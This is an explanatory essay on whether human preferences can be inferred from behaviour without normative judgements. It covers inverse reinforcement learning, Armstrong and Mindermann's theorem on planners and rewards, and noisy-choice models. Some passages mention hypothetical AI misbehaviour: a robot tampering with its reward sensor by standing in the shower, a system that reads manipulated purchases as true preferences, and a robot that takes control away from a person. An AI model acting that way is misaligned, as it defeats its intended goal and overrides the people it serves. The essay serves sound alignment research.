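# Which assumptions about human behaviour can be used to infer preferences without deciding what people ought to want?

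## Inferring preferences from behaviour, and what counts as a normative commitment

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do or say. Economists use it to predict how households will respond to a new tax, and engineers use it to give a machine a goal that nobody has managed to write down. It always needs an account of how wants turn into choices, because people do not reliably do what would get them what they want. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts writing it a month before the deadline, and still misses the deadline.

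At least three explanations fit these events. The student may have wanted to submit on time but underestimated the work. The student may instead have wanted to submit on time but, each evening, given too much weight to whatever was pleasant then. Or the student may simply like writing late into the night, in which case nothing went wrong. An observer who sees only the hours worked cannot rule out this last explanation, even if it seems implausible.

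A helper who thinks the student underestimated the work would warn that papers take longer than the student expects. If the student instead overvalues the near term, a better forecast would do little good, and the helper might set a series of earlier deadlines. A helper who thinks the student loves late nights would leave the student alone or, as Shah and colleagues joke, delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again. A program that assumes people overvalue the near term may still infer this love of late nights, because it has to account for the long nights the student works. A program that makes the more common assumption, that people usually pick the better option and otherwise err at random, cannot distinguish a student who underestimated the work from one who overestimated it and hoped to finish even later.

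### Policies, rewards and planners

Computer scientists describe such cases with four terms. A state is everything about the situation at one moment that affects what happens next, such as the days left, the pages written and how tired the student is. An action is something the student can do in a state, such as writing, sleeping or going out. A policy describes what the student does, or how likely the student is to do it, in every state, including states that never come up. (Rawat and Rust (2026) warn in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, their survey of the two fields, that in economics the same word means taxes and regulations.) A reward function gives each state and action a number for how much the student wants it.

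Inverse reinforcement learning infers preferences from sequences of actions and represents them as a reward function. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Route recommendations based on these inferred preferences were 16 to 24 per cent better.

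The remaining term comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the bridge from reward to policy a planner: the process, with all its biases, that turns a person's reward function into what the person does. In symbols,

$$p(R) = \pi,$$

where $R$ is the reward function, $p$ the planner and $\pi$ the policy. Watching someone reveals $\pi$ at best, and the analyst has to split it into two unknowns. The student who misjudged the work and the student who gave in to pleasant evenings have the same $R$, with a high number on submitting in time, and different planners. The lover of late nights has a different $R$ and a planner with nothing wrong with it.

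The analyst therefore has to assume something about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that without such an assumption, every reward function remains possible. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls the assumed link between policy and reward a "model of behavior" and lists the common ones, including perfect optimality, optimality within a margin, and several versions of noisy choice. Even when the analyst assumes one of these models and knows the policy exactly, more than one reward function fits.

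### Why infer a reward instead of copying the behaviour

Copying what someone does would avoid much of this trouble. A program can learn a policy directly from records of what the person did in each state, with no theory about what they want, and for many jobs that is enough. But a faithful copy of the student would also miss the deadline. Armstrong and Mindermann give the usual reasons for going beyond copying, which are that the machine may have to outperform the person, cope with new surroundings, or work towards a goal that people can read and check.

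Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained simulated four-legged robots by two methods and then disabled two of the legs. The robot trained by imitation failed completely. The other method had inferred a reward function separate from the mechanics of the body, and with that reward the robot learned to crawl.

According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), demonstrations from one fixed environment only partly determine the reward, so the inferred reward carries over only to environments that are similar enough in the relevant respects. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car. If its designers infer drivers' preferences from how they drive in city traffic, without separating those preferences from the effects of the traffic, the car may drive well in the city and badly in the country.

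Economists also infer preferences because they want to judge changes as well as predict them. Denmark had taxed new cars heavily for so long that there was almost no record of how its consumers behaved under lower rates. Gillingham and colleagues, whose study Rawat and Rust summarise, inferred what Danish consumers want from cars and then simulated the market under other taxes. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol raised the welfare of most citizens, brought in more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A reward function that predicts well was enough to forecast sales and emissions, but the conclusion about welfare also depends on the view that people are better off when they get what ranks high in that function. This view is a judgement about what is good for people, though a popular and tolerant one, and in this study the economists needed it only after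 they had inferred the preferences.

### Three meanings of "normative"

Researchers use "normative" to mean at least three things, which makes it hard to discuss whether the inference of preferences itself requires a judgement about what people ought to want.

Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption about the reward or the planner normative if observation cannot establish it and it lets an algorithm choose between the reward-planner pairs that fit the behaviour. They compare the gap between behaviour and preferences to David Hume's point that descriptions of how things are do not imply how they ought to be. The comparison is only partial, because on most views what a person wants is a fact about that person, much as an infection is a fact about a patient even if the doctor knows it only by its symptoms. Doctors also need assumptions that the symptoms do not supply, and nobody calls those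 assumptions ethical. Hume's point fits better if, as some philosophers think, there is no fact about what a person wants beyond the most sensible interpretation of what the person does. On that view, deciding what counts as sensible partly determines what the person wants.

In decision theory, "normative" usually refers to a standard of rational choice, which concerns how well someone pursues given ends. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) takes this usage from economics. In the paper, normative models specify optimal decisions with respect to, for example, some utility function (the economist's counterpart of a reward function), and descriptive models capture decisions as they are actually made. The analyst imposes the normative factors and learns the descriptive ones from data.

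The best-known such standard is expected utility theory, which requires people to choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average value. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) stress in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable. A student who craves sleepless nights and arranges for them efficiently meets this standard. Ho and Griffiths (2021) write in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that the theory's axioms "can be widely agreed" to characterise rational behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles. Some participants changed their minds when the experimenters argued for one of the answers.

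A normative commitment is a judgement about what a person ought to want or what is good for them, such as the claim that the student should care less about papers and more about sleep. Inferring preferences without deciding what people ought to want requires excluding only judgements of this kind. The inference will still need assumptions that go beyond behaviour, and it may be able to use a standard of rational choice without making a normative commitment.

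In practice, these meanings are hard to separate. Armstrong and Mindermann's "normative assumptions" encode beliefs about which reward functions are more likely and about what counts as approximately rational. Suppose a programmer gives a low prior probability to reward functions that assign high reward to staying up late. The programmer may have based this on a survey of students, or may disapprove of staying up late. The program contains the same number in both cases, so nobody can tell the programmer's reason by inspecting it.

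A standard of rational choice can also introduce a normative judgement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend modelling people as making good use of limited time and computation, partly because such a model ties preferences to how people would act if they were more thoughtful, reflective and informed. How the student would act after a week's reflection is a factual question, though a hard one, but letting the reflective student's wishes override the tired student's requires a judgement about whose wishes deserve the help.

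Even choosing which questions to ask can involve a normative commitment. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that the possible comparisons are endless, so anyone eliciting preferences has to pick a few, and argues that the method inevitably embeds assumptions about what is worth caring about, such as individual consumption or collective goods. That seems right when a survey's designers never ask about collective goods and then treat them as worth nothing. Designers who draw no conclusions about what they didn't ask make a smaller commitment, since they have only chosen a topic.

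### Four questions to put to an assumption

A descriptive generalisation is a claim about how people in fact decide, which evidence can support or refute. Four questions help to tell one from a normative commitment in disguise:

1. Can anyone test the generalisation on evidence that does not presuppose what the person wants?
2. Does it improve prediction?
3. Would people who disagree about what is good for the person still agree on it?
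4. When an analyst uses it to correct the inferred reward, which choices does the analyst call mistakes, and on what ground?

There is independent evidence for the claim that people underestimate how long their own work will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would hand it in. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, an average that excludes four who had still not finished when the records stopped. Fewer than a third met their best estimate, and fewer than half met the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as it could. Checking these forecasts requires only the completion dates, so nobody has to know how the students felt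 about their theses. The test assumes that the students answered sincerely, but that is a factual assumption about their reports, and every survey needs it.

The generalisation is narrower than its name suggests. Buehler and colleagues note that people who finish later than they predicted still typically meet important deadlines, so the student who misses one is less typical than he or she first appears. *Self-regulation of time*, a 2022 article on how students estimate time, reports that researchers disagree about whether people generally underestimate or overestimate, and it distinguishes estimates of how many minutes a task will take from predictions of the date it will be finished. A program that corrected every estimate for the thesis students' error would sometimes adjust in the wrong direction.

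Accurate prediction can't always settle what someone wants. Ho and Griffiths ask that a theory of human decisions be accurate in the setting at hand and generalise to any other setting where an engineer needs a forecast. An assumption that improves both is justified as a description. But two planner-reward pairs that produce the same policy make the same predictions, however much they differ about what the student wants. Prediction can distinguish two accounts only where they predict different behaviour, and a researcher usually has to change something to create such a case. In a later study, Buehler and colleagues instructed some participants to connect relevant past experiences with their forecasts, and the optimism disappeared. One would expect this result if the fault lies in the forecasting, whereas a taste for late nights gives no reason to expect it.

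When people disagree about a generalisation in a way that follows their differences in values, the generalisation probably contains some of those values. Suppose a supervisor thinks that papers come first and a friend thinks that sleep does. Both can accept that the thesis students took three weeks longer than they had predicted. They are less likely to agree that the student who missed the deadline "gave too much weight" to pleasant evenings, since the friend may think the evenings got about the weight they deserved. Agreement does not make a generalisation true, however, because two people can share a prejudice.

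Suppose the supervisor and the friend both accept that the student's forecast was wrong. Calling a choice a mistake means not counting it as evidence of what the person wants, and this needs a justification. Factual error is among the least contentious. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for governing how AI systems change people's preferences, uses this justification in a limited way. It prohibits a system from acting in ways that are expected to increase the error in beliefs that shape someone's preferences, and allows it to help reduce that error where reliable evidence is available. The proposal acknowledges that judgements of error can be uncertain.

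There is good evidence that the student's forecast was wrong, since the two weeks came and went. It is much less clear what the student would have done with an accurate one. The student might have started earlier, written a shorter paper, or missed this deadline and slept. An analyst who concludes that the student would have started earlier may know the student well, or may simply think that papers ought to come first.

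## Why behaviour alone does not separate preferences from biases

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that no amount of observation is enough for an analyst to find out what the student would have done with an accurate forecast. They assume that the analyst has perfect knowledge of the student's surroundings and whole policy, which is far more than any real observer has. Such an analyst can already predict what the student will do in every situation, so further observation adds nothing. The policy covers what the student says, because speaking is an action. It can also cover how the student changes with experience, because the state can include everything that has happened so far.

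### The theorem

A planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ are compatible with a policy $\pi$ if the planner turns that reward function into that policy, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$. To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.

A person with this planner would act the same way no matter what they wanted, and nobody believes that the student is like that. But the policy is consistent with this planner, so an analyst who rejects it is relying on other information. Armstrong and Mindermann add that any planner that can produce $\pi$ does so from some reward function, which is true by definition. Behaviour therefore rules out planners that could not have produced it, but no reward functions.

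Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but this is harmless because it also preserves the order of preference. Other ambiguities disappear if the analyst can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. More observation would not remove the ambiguity in the theorem, because the theorem already assumes that the analyst knows what the person would do everywhere.

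### One student, five explanations

Suppose the student faces only two situations, an evening when the deadline is far off and an evening when it is near, and can either write or go out. The student goes out when the deadline is far off and writes when it is near. All five pairs in this table produce that policy.

| Pair | Far: write | Far: go out | Near: write | Near: go out | What the planner does |
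|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Goes out if the deadline is far off, whatever the rewards; otherwise takes the action with the higher reward |
| Sign-flipped | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Goes out if the deadline is far off, whatever the rewards; otherwise takes the action with the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Goes out if the deadline is far off and writes if it is near, whatever the rewards |
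| Greedy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Always takes the action with the higher reward |
| Anti-greedy | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | Always takes the action with the lower reward |

In the intended pair, the student wants to write on both evenings but gives in to temptation while there is still time, which is how a friend might describe the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate, because anyone can build them mechanically from any policy. In the indifferent pair, the student wants nothing and acts from habit. In the greedy pair, the student wants to do exactly what they do, and in the anti-greedy pair, the student wants to do the opposite and fails every time.

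The sign-flipped pair describes a student who dislikes writing and, once the deadline is near, picks the less attractive option. To construct it, Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. It follows that

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi.$$

The same two minus signs work on any pair, so every explanation of a person's behaviour has a twin with the opposite preferences.

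The choice among these pairs matters when someone tries to help the student. Suppose the intended pair is the true one, and a helper can arrange how the student spends one evening of each kind. A helper who knew the true pair would have the student write on both evenings, for a total reward of 2. A helper who believed the greedy pair would leave the student alone, for a total of 1. A helper who believed the sign-flipped pair would have the student go out on both evenings, for a total of 0.

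### How much a wrong guess can cost

Regret measures this kind of loss. The regret of a policy, for a given reward function, is the total reward that the best policy would be expected to earn minus the total that this policy is expected to earn:

$$\operatorname{Reg}(\pi, R) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi}.$$

In the example, believing the greedy pair leads to a regret of 1 and believing the sign-flipped pair to a regret of 2.

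Armstrong and Mindermann take a general bound on regret from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied machines that receive their rewards through a possibly faulty sensor. One of their examples is a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and registers the maximum reward. If any fault is possible, the robot cannot tell whether the shower reading is false or the reading it gets from baking cakes is. In preference inference, the person's behaviour corresponds to the sensor reading and the planner to the fault. The bound is that whatever policy $\pi$ a helper follows,

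$$\max_{R} \operatorname{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \operatorname{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

Under some reward function, the helper's policy is at least half as bad as the worst possible policy, and by the theorem, the person's behaviour cannot rule out that reward function.

The proof pairs each reward function $R$ with its negative, $-R$. It uses the $R$ with the widest gap between the best achievable total, $M$, and the worst, $m$. This gap is the largest possible regret. If the helper's policy earns $v$ under $R$, its regret is $M - v$. Under $-R$, the best achievable total is $-m$ and the policy earns $-v$, so its regret is $v - m$. The two regrets add up to $M - m$, so at least one of them is half the gap or more.

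With rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret over the student's two evenings is 4, for instance if writing is worth 1, going out is worth −1, and the helper arranges two evenings out. A helper who tosses a coin each evening never causes an expected regret above 2, whatever the student wants. The bound implies that a helper who assumes nothing cannot guarantee a lower expected regret than this, even with complete knowledge of the student's behaviour.

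This is a statement about the worst case, which may be very unlikely. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising, because if every fault is possible, the reading has no connection with the truth. The practical question is how little one has to assume to restore that connection. A reviewer of an earlier draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought carrying over the bound had taken little work, and urged them to emphasise their answer to this question, which concerns simplicity.

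### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

When rival theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. This rule, Occam's razor, might be expected to eliminate the theory that a student always does the opposite of what he or she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. They prove two parts of their argument but only argue for the third.

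They first prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest pairs available. Take the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. Running its planner on its reward function yields the policy, and from the policy a few more lines of code yield the indifferent pair, since its planner simply outputs the policy and its reward function is zero everywhere. Writing $K$ for complexity, $p_\pi$ for the indifferent planner and $c$ for the length of the extra code,

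$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c.$$

Similar constructions give the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. A pair and its sign-flipped version also differ in complexity by at most $c$, because inserting two minus signs turns either one into the other.

Both proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which $c$ is small. Somebody could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the intended pair and every other pair takes a million characters, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable" that excludes such languages. The reviewer of the earlier draft noted that the number of pairs within a given distance of the minimum grows exponentially with that distance, so this kind of result means little unless the constant is small.

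Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. Requiring only the reward function to be simple favours the indifferent pair, whose rewards are all zero, and requiring only the planner to be simple favours the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three, but a pair that combines the indifferent pair in some situations with the greedy pair in the rest can still meet this requirement. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalising programs that run slowly. This does not rule out the indifferent pair, which takes about as long to run as the policy itself. The greedy pair seems slower because it has to call the policy once for each possible action, but they sketch a way to avoid this delay if planners can read the source code of reward functions.

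Third, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a reasonable pair, meaning one that matches human judgements about rationality, is considerably more complex than the simplest pair. They cannot prove this, because a proof would need a precise definition of "reasonable", which would already solve most of the problem. They argue that such a pair has to specify the size of every bias in every situation, which takes a great deal of numerical detail. They also argue that the policy does not settle these details, because judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people, and even with the order in which an interviewer asks the questions. Finally, people have long looked for a simple theory of human rationality without finding one.

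### Does the argument prove too much?

One objection is that the same reasoning would discredit Occam's razor in physics, which few people would accept. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. Someone could instead propose that the universe began with nothing and that its only law is a list of everything that happens. Or they could propose initial conditions that contain the whole history, with laws that change nothing. A few extra lines would turn the best physical theory into either of these, so both are nearly as simple as that theory.

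The objection is stronger if the intended pair might be the shortest program for the person's behaviour. The shortest way to write out the policy inside the indifferent planner would then be to write out the intended planner and reward function and run the planner on the reward function. The indifferent pair would therefore contain the intended pair and be slightly longer. Everything Armstrong and Mindermann prove is consistent with this possibility. The complexity of human biases doesn't count against it, because complicated biases produce complicated behaviour, and only the difference in length between the two pairs matters. The long search for a theory of rationality is weak evidence against it, because physicists haven't finished their search either, and nobody treats that as a failure of Occam's razor.

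In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong answers the comparison with physics by imagining a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could distinguish this theory from Einstein's, so an engineer could use either. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also agree on every prediction, but a machine that tries to satisfy one will behave very differently from a machine that tries to satisfy the other.

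This answer is right about prediction, but physicists also ask what would have happened if something had been different, and for that they need to separate laws from conditions. A mere list of events can't be used to work out whether a bridge would have stood in a weaker wind. Physicists can make the separation because they can watch the same laws operate under many different conditions, and a proposed law that works for only one set of conditions soon looks contrived. An observer of a single person, however, sees one planner working on what is, in this framework, one reward function. To learn how the planner would treat other rewards, the observer would have to change what the person wants, or find tasks in which the goal is already known.

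Another reply is that if a great many pairs are about as simple as the intended one, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the intended one to be the simplest. This has some force, but it assumes that each of these pairs is equally likely to be the simplest. Most of them may be the intended pair with something pointless added, which always makes them a little longer. The reply is stronger if, as seems likely, the brain does not contain a single reward function and a separate process that pursues it. The shortest program for human behaviour might then have many parts and no natural division into those two.

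Armstrong has also restated the case in terms of information. According to *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's full policy, so something else has to supply the difference. The intended pair lets an analyst calculate how far the person falls short in each situation, whereas the greedy pair implies that the person never falls short. Yet a short program can contain information that its output does not reveal. If the shortest program that generates the policy works by using the intended pair, it already contains the facts about bias, and specifying them takes no extra information. To show that they do require extra information, Armstrong would have to show that there is no short way to derive the biases from the policy. Nobody has found a short way, which is some evidence that none exists, but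 neither possibility has been proved.

*Bias in rationality is much worse than noise* treats the sign flip as the most compact illustration that simplicity does not help. The illustration works even if the intended pair is the simplest of all, because its sign-flipped twin is then only a couple of minus signs longer. The usual weighting halves the probability of an explanation for each extra binary digit, so even this small difference favours the intended pair. But the difference is poor evidence about what a student wants, because which twin carries the minus signs depends on the notation. Some engineers write programs that maximise rewards and others write programs that minimise costs, and either approach can produce the same machine.

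However, the weak assumption that people generally move towards what they want is enough to exclude the twin, since someone who reliably avoids something probably doesn't want it. A supervisor who values papers and a friend who values sleep can both accept this assumption. It also excludes the anti-greedy pair. A further assumption, that people want something and sometimes fail to get it, excludes the indifferent and greedy pairs.

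The less absurd alternatives are harder to exclude. The discussion of *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* includes the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. Drinking the coffee could be a mistake because the person would rather be able to wake up without it, or avoiding heroin could be the mistake because they would seek it out after trying it. Both accounts fit the behaviour and portray someone who mostly pursues what they want. Choosing between them requires a more specific view about which of a person's possible reactions show what they want.

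### Evidence from inside the decision process

The theorem concerns what follows from behaviour, but a mind also has internal processes. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difference with a poker hand, based on an example by Xavier O'Rourke. Alice holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds a pair of tens. That is improbable, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice can call, which means matching Bob's bet and comparing hands, or fold and lose what she has already staked.

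Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob. She may want to win money, or she may want Bob and hope to put him in a good mood by losing to him. If she wants money, she should call when she thinks her hand is better than his and fold when she thinks it is worse. If she wants to lose, she should do the opposite. So if she calls, either she wants money and expects to win, or she wants Bob and expects to lose. From the call alone, we can infer how her belief and desire are paired, but not what either one is.

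Asking Alice might not help either. *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* points out that people have strong motives to mislead others about both sexual interest and poker strategy. Her earlier play may not settle the question, since an Alice who wants Bob might have played hard all evening so that he would enjoy beating a worthy opponent. In real life, her friends could probably still tell what she wants from how she responds when Bob flirts or what she does after glimpsing his cards. *Figuring out what Alice wants* accepts this, but attributes their success to what people already assume about one another. A being could in principle want Bob and yet behave in every situation exactly like someone who wants money. We set aside such a strange being because we know, or think we know, what humans are like.

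Giving a program text to read does not by itself solve this problem. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) considers giving a program psychology papers, fiction and all of Wikipedia. A program with no concept of a preference would treat these texts as more human behaviour. It could learn to predict them without taking them as true, as it might predict a dishonest politician's speech. Armstrong hopes that a few labelled examples of preferences and biases might be enough for the program to start using such texts as evidence. He also describes a pessimistic possibility, in which preferences and biases share so much machinery in the brain that examples of each do not generalise.

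Suppose an observer can read the program that Alice runs. One possible program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if the chance is below one half. Both programs call in this hand, but the first looks like the program of someone who wants money, and the second like that of someone who wants to lose. Reading the program therefore gives the observer evidence about what Alice wants that her call alone could not.

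This reading depends on the variable names, and labelling a number "chance of winning" does not make it one. In *Figuring out what Alice wants part II*, Armstrong considers a number that varies with how confident Bob looks. It might represent the strength of Bob's hand. But if Alice thinks Bob is a habitual bluffer, his confidence would suggest weak cards, and the same line of code would have the opposite meaning. If the program revises the number in the right direction whenever Bob turns over his cards, the number is plausibly an estimate of those cards. An observer can check this without knowing what Alice wants, so this evidence passes the first of the four questions.

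The post also describes a harder case from Codenames, a word game in which one player hints at a word and a teammate guesses it. Bob says "aquatic", meaning "dolphin", and Alice's program picks "New York". Its model of how Bob associates words also becomes less accurate with every round. Alice may be trying to win with a terrible model of her teammate, or trying to lose with a good one. Armstrong suggests looking at the rest of the program. If the faulty model is part of a larger one that Alice uses whenever she meets Bob or thinks about him, it makes sense to say that she is trying to understand him and failing.

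Even with a complete map of Alice's mind, researchers would need a rule that connects some part of it to what she wants. In the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong proposes to infer preferences from how people label outcomes as better or worse when they imagine situations, and he acknowledges that this is an additional assumption. A critic in the same discussion objects that people who imagine a friend's situation also have in mind the friend's likes and dislikes, which are not their own. Researchers would also have to decide whether a reflex, such as pulling back from a spider, expresses a preference. The proposal is a reasonable account of what wanting involves, and people with different ideas of a good life could agree on it. They would find it harder to agree on which label should prevail when someone's labels change over time, for example when an outcome looks better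 on Friday night than it did on Monday morning.

### Whether the missing assumptions are ethical

The theorem proves that inferring preferences requires assumptions that behaviour cannot supply, but not that these must be judgements about what people ought to want. The same argument applies to beliefs. Alice's call does not reveal what she believes about Bob's cards, because any belief is compatible with anything she does, given a suitably peculiar account of the rest of her mind. Armstrong writes in *Learning human preferences* that preferences, beliefs and biases are all impossible to deduce separately from a policy. Yet nobody would conclude that it takes an ethical judgement to say that Alice thinks she has the better hand.

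Armstrong and Mindermann, who liken their result to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", also express it in terms of probability. To work out how likely a policy is, given a reward function, an analyst has to average over planners:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p).$$

The sum is undefined without the last term, which gives the probability of each planner. In the formula, this missing term appears to be an ordinary factual matter of how common different ways of making decisions are. The comparison with Hume holds for logical form, because in both cases the conclusion needs a kind of premise that the evidence does not contain. But someone who thinks the student's ambitions are foolish can accept that the student wants to submit on time and still deny that the student ought to.

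An "ought" does come in when a machine acts on the inferred reward. *The Specification Trap* (2025) criticises this step, objecting that inverse reinforcement learning uses descriptive facts about behaviour as normative specifications for an AI system. It calls this the is-ought gap "presented as a modeling choice". The criticism would still apply if we could infer preferences from behaviour without error, since we would still need a reason to satisfy them. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns only the gap between behaviour and wants, not the further gap between wants and what a helper should do.

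Recent work in machine learning treats that gap as a technical problem. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), the theorem leaves researchers with two options. They can assume a model of how rewards lead to behaviour, or they can learn one from examples in which the rewards are known. Neither requires a judgement about what people ought to want, but the quality of the examples depends on how good the evidence is that people had the goals recorded for them.

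The position is harder to defend if interpretation partly determines what a person wants. Armstrong leans towards this view in the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, where he argues that the assumptions people use to interpret one another are part of the definition of human values, and that there are no values to be found without them. Choosing an assumption can then still be a matter of convention, like deciding where a hill ends and a mountain begins. But because no fact constrains the choice, an analyst's own view of what is worth wanting can more easily influence it, and nobody could show that the result was wrong.

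### Deciding what to leave out

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar difficulty without using the theorem. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks how to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considers this problem wide open, even for a simple being in a toy world.

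Christiano explains that perfectly accurate prediction only reproduces the person's behaviour, so a copy of the student would also miss the deadline. Doing better requires a model of the person's mistakes to specify which parts of the behaviour to discard. Christiano therefore calls this error model "the main affair". He doubts that it would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. He also thinks that a principled answer to what the brain optimises, if someone found one, would probably be something like reproductive success, which is not the answer anybody is looking for.

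He makes an exception for narrow tasks. A person driving from one place to another behaves roughly rationally, and a simple account of driving errors is good enough. A similarly simple account of the errors people make in designing a city or running a company probably would not be. The exception also matters for values, because people who want quite different things from life can agree that a missed turning was a mistake, but are much less likely to agree on what counts as a mistake in designing a city.

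Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, observes that they buy the products, and concludes that they must like them. On one account, the buyers are rational and, having seen the advertisement, want the product. On the other, their preferences have not changed, and the advertisement has overridden them. Both accounts predict the purchase, but only the first supports the system's conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest calling an action an override if it puts people in situations where their own behaviour leads to high regret. They note the odd consequence that a machine that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding that person's preferences. To apply the test, an analyst must first decide what the people want.

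They also conclude that a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person. Someone could accept everything the robot had inferred and still object that people are entitled to make some of their own mistakes.

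## People usually pick the better option, with some randomness

The assumption that people generally move towards what they want excludes the most absurd explanations of the student's behaviour, but it is too vague to turn a record of choices into a reward function. The noisy-choice model makes it exact. If option $a$ is worth $v(a)$ to a person, the probability that the person chooses it is

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(v(a)/\sigma)}{\sum_b \exp(v(b)/\sigma)}.$$

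The sum runs over every available option $b$, and the noise scale $\sigma$ controls how random the choices are. With two options worth 1 and 0 and a noise scale of 1, the person picks the better one 73 per cent of the time. A noise scale of 0.25 raises this to 98 per cent, and a noise scale of 4 lowers it to 56 per cent. Researchers in machine learning often use $1/\sigma$ instead and call it the rationality coefficient. When a choice has later consequences, $v(a)$ includes their value.

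The formula implies not only that people choose better options more often, but also that the ratio of how often they choose any two options depends only on the difference in value between them. Adding a new option should therefore reduce how often they choose each old one by the same proportion. In a standard counterexample from economics, a commuter drives on half of all days and takes a blue bus on the other half. If the company adds an identical red bus, the formula predicts that the commuter will drive on only a third of days, though most people would expect the driving to stay at about half. Anyone can test this prediction without knowing how the commuter ought to travel, or even which way the commuter prefers. The model is therefore a descriptive generalisation, and it is false in some known cases.

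This assumption can also be applied to many kinds of behaviour. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) apply it to demonstrations, corrections, spoken instructions and even switching a robot off, which they treat as a choice between the robot stopping and carrying on. The analyst has to decide which options the person was choosing from, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to wrong conclusions about the person's preferences.

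### Two derivations

The economist Daniel McFadden derived the formula for single choices in 1973 by assuming that people make no errors, and John Rust extended the result to sequences of choices in 1987. As Rawat and Rust explain, a perfectly rational person in a given state would normally do the same thing every time, but people in what looks like the same state do different things. Economists therefore add to each option's value $v(a)$ a term $\varepsilon(a)$ that the person knows and the observer does not. The person always takes the option with the highest total, $v(a) + \varepsilon(a)$. If these terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with scale $\sigma$, the frequencies of people's choices follow the formula exactly.

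Researchers choose this distribution largely because it is convenient. Rawat and Rust call it restrictive and note that a normal distribution gives no such simple expression. They also call it restrictive to assume, as is usual, that the unseen terms are unrelated from one period to the next. A driver who avoids hills all week because the brakes feel soft would violate this assumption.

In machine learning, Brian Ziebart and colleagues started from the observer's ignorance instead. They take some features of behaviour, such as minutes on the road and metres climbed, and consider every policy that matches the person's average totals. From these they select the policy with the highest entropy,

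$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a),$$

which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. This policy commits the observer to as little as possible beyond the data. It turns out to have the noisy-choice form, and the weights that make the averages match become the inferred reward function. Jeon and colleagues reach the formula by a similar argument about someone who settles for a choice that falls short of the best by a fixed amount on average. With options worth 1 and 0, a noise scale of 1 corresponds to an average shortfall of 0.27.

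Rawat and Rust describe Ziebart's method and the economists' models as "nearly isomorphic" under the standard assumptions. Researchers in the two fields can fit the same equations to the same data and get the same rewards, while disagreeing about where the randomness comes from.

### What Google Maps learned from 110 million trips

Driving is the kind of narrow task for which Christiano thought a simple account of errors would be good enough. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, fitted several versions of the noisy-choice model to travellers' routes. Their largest reward function has 360 million parameters, and they tested it on 10 million trips not used to train it.

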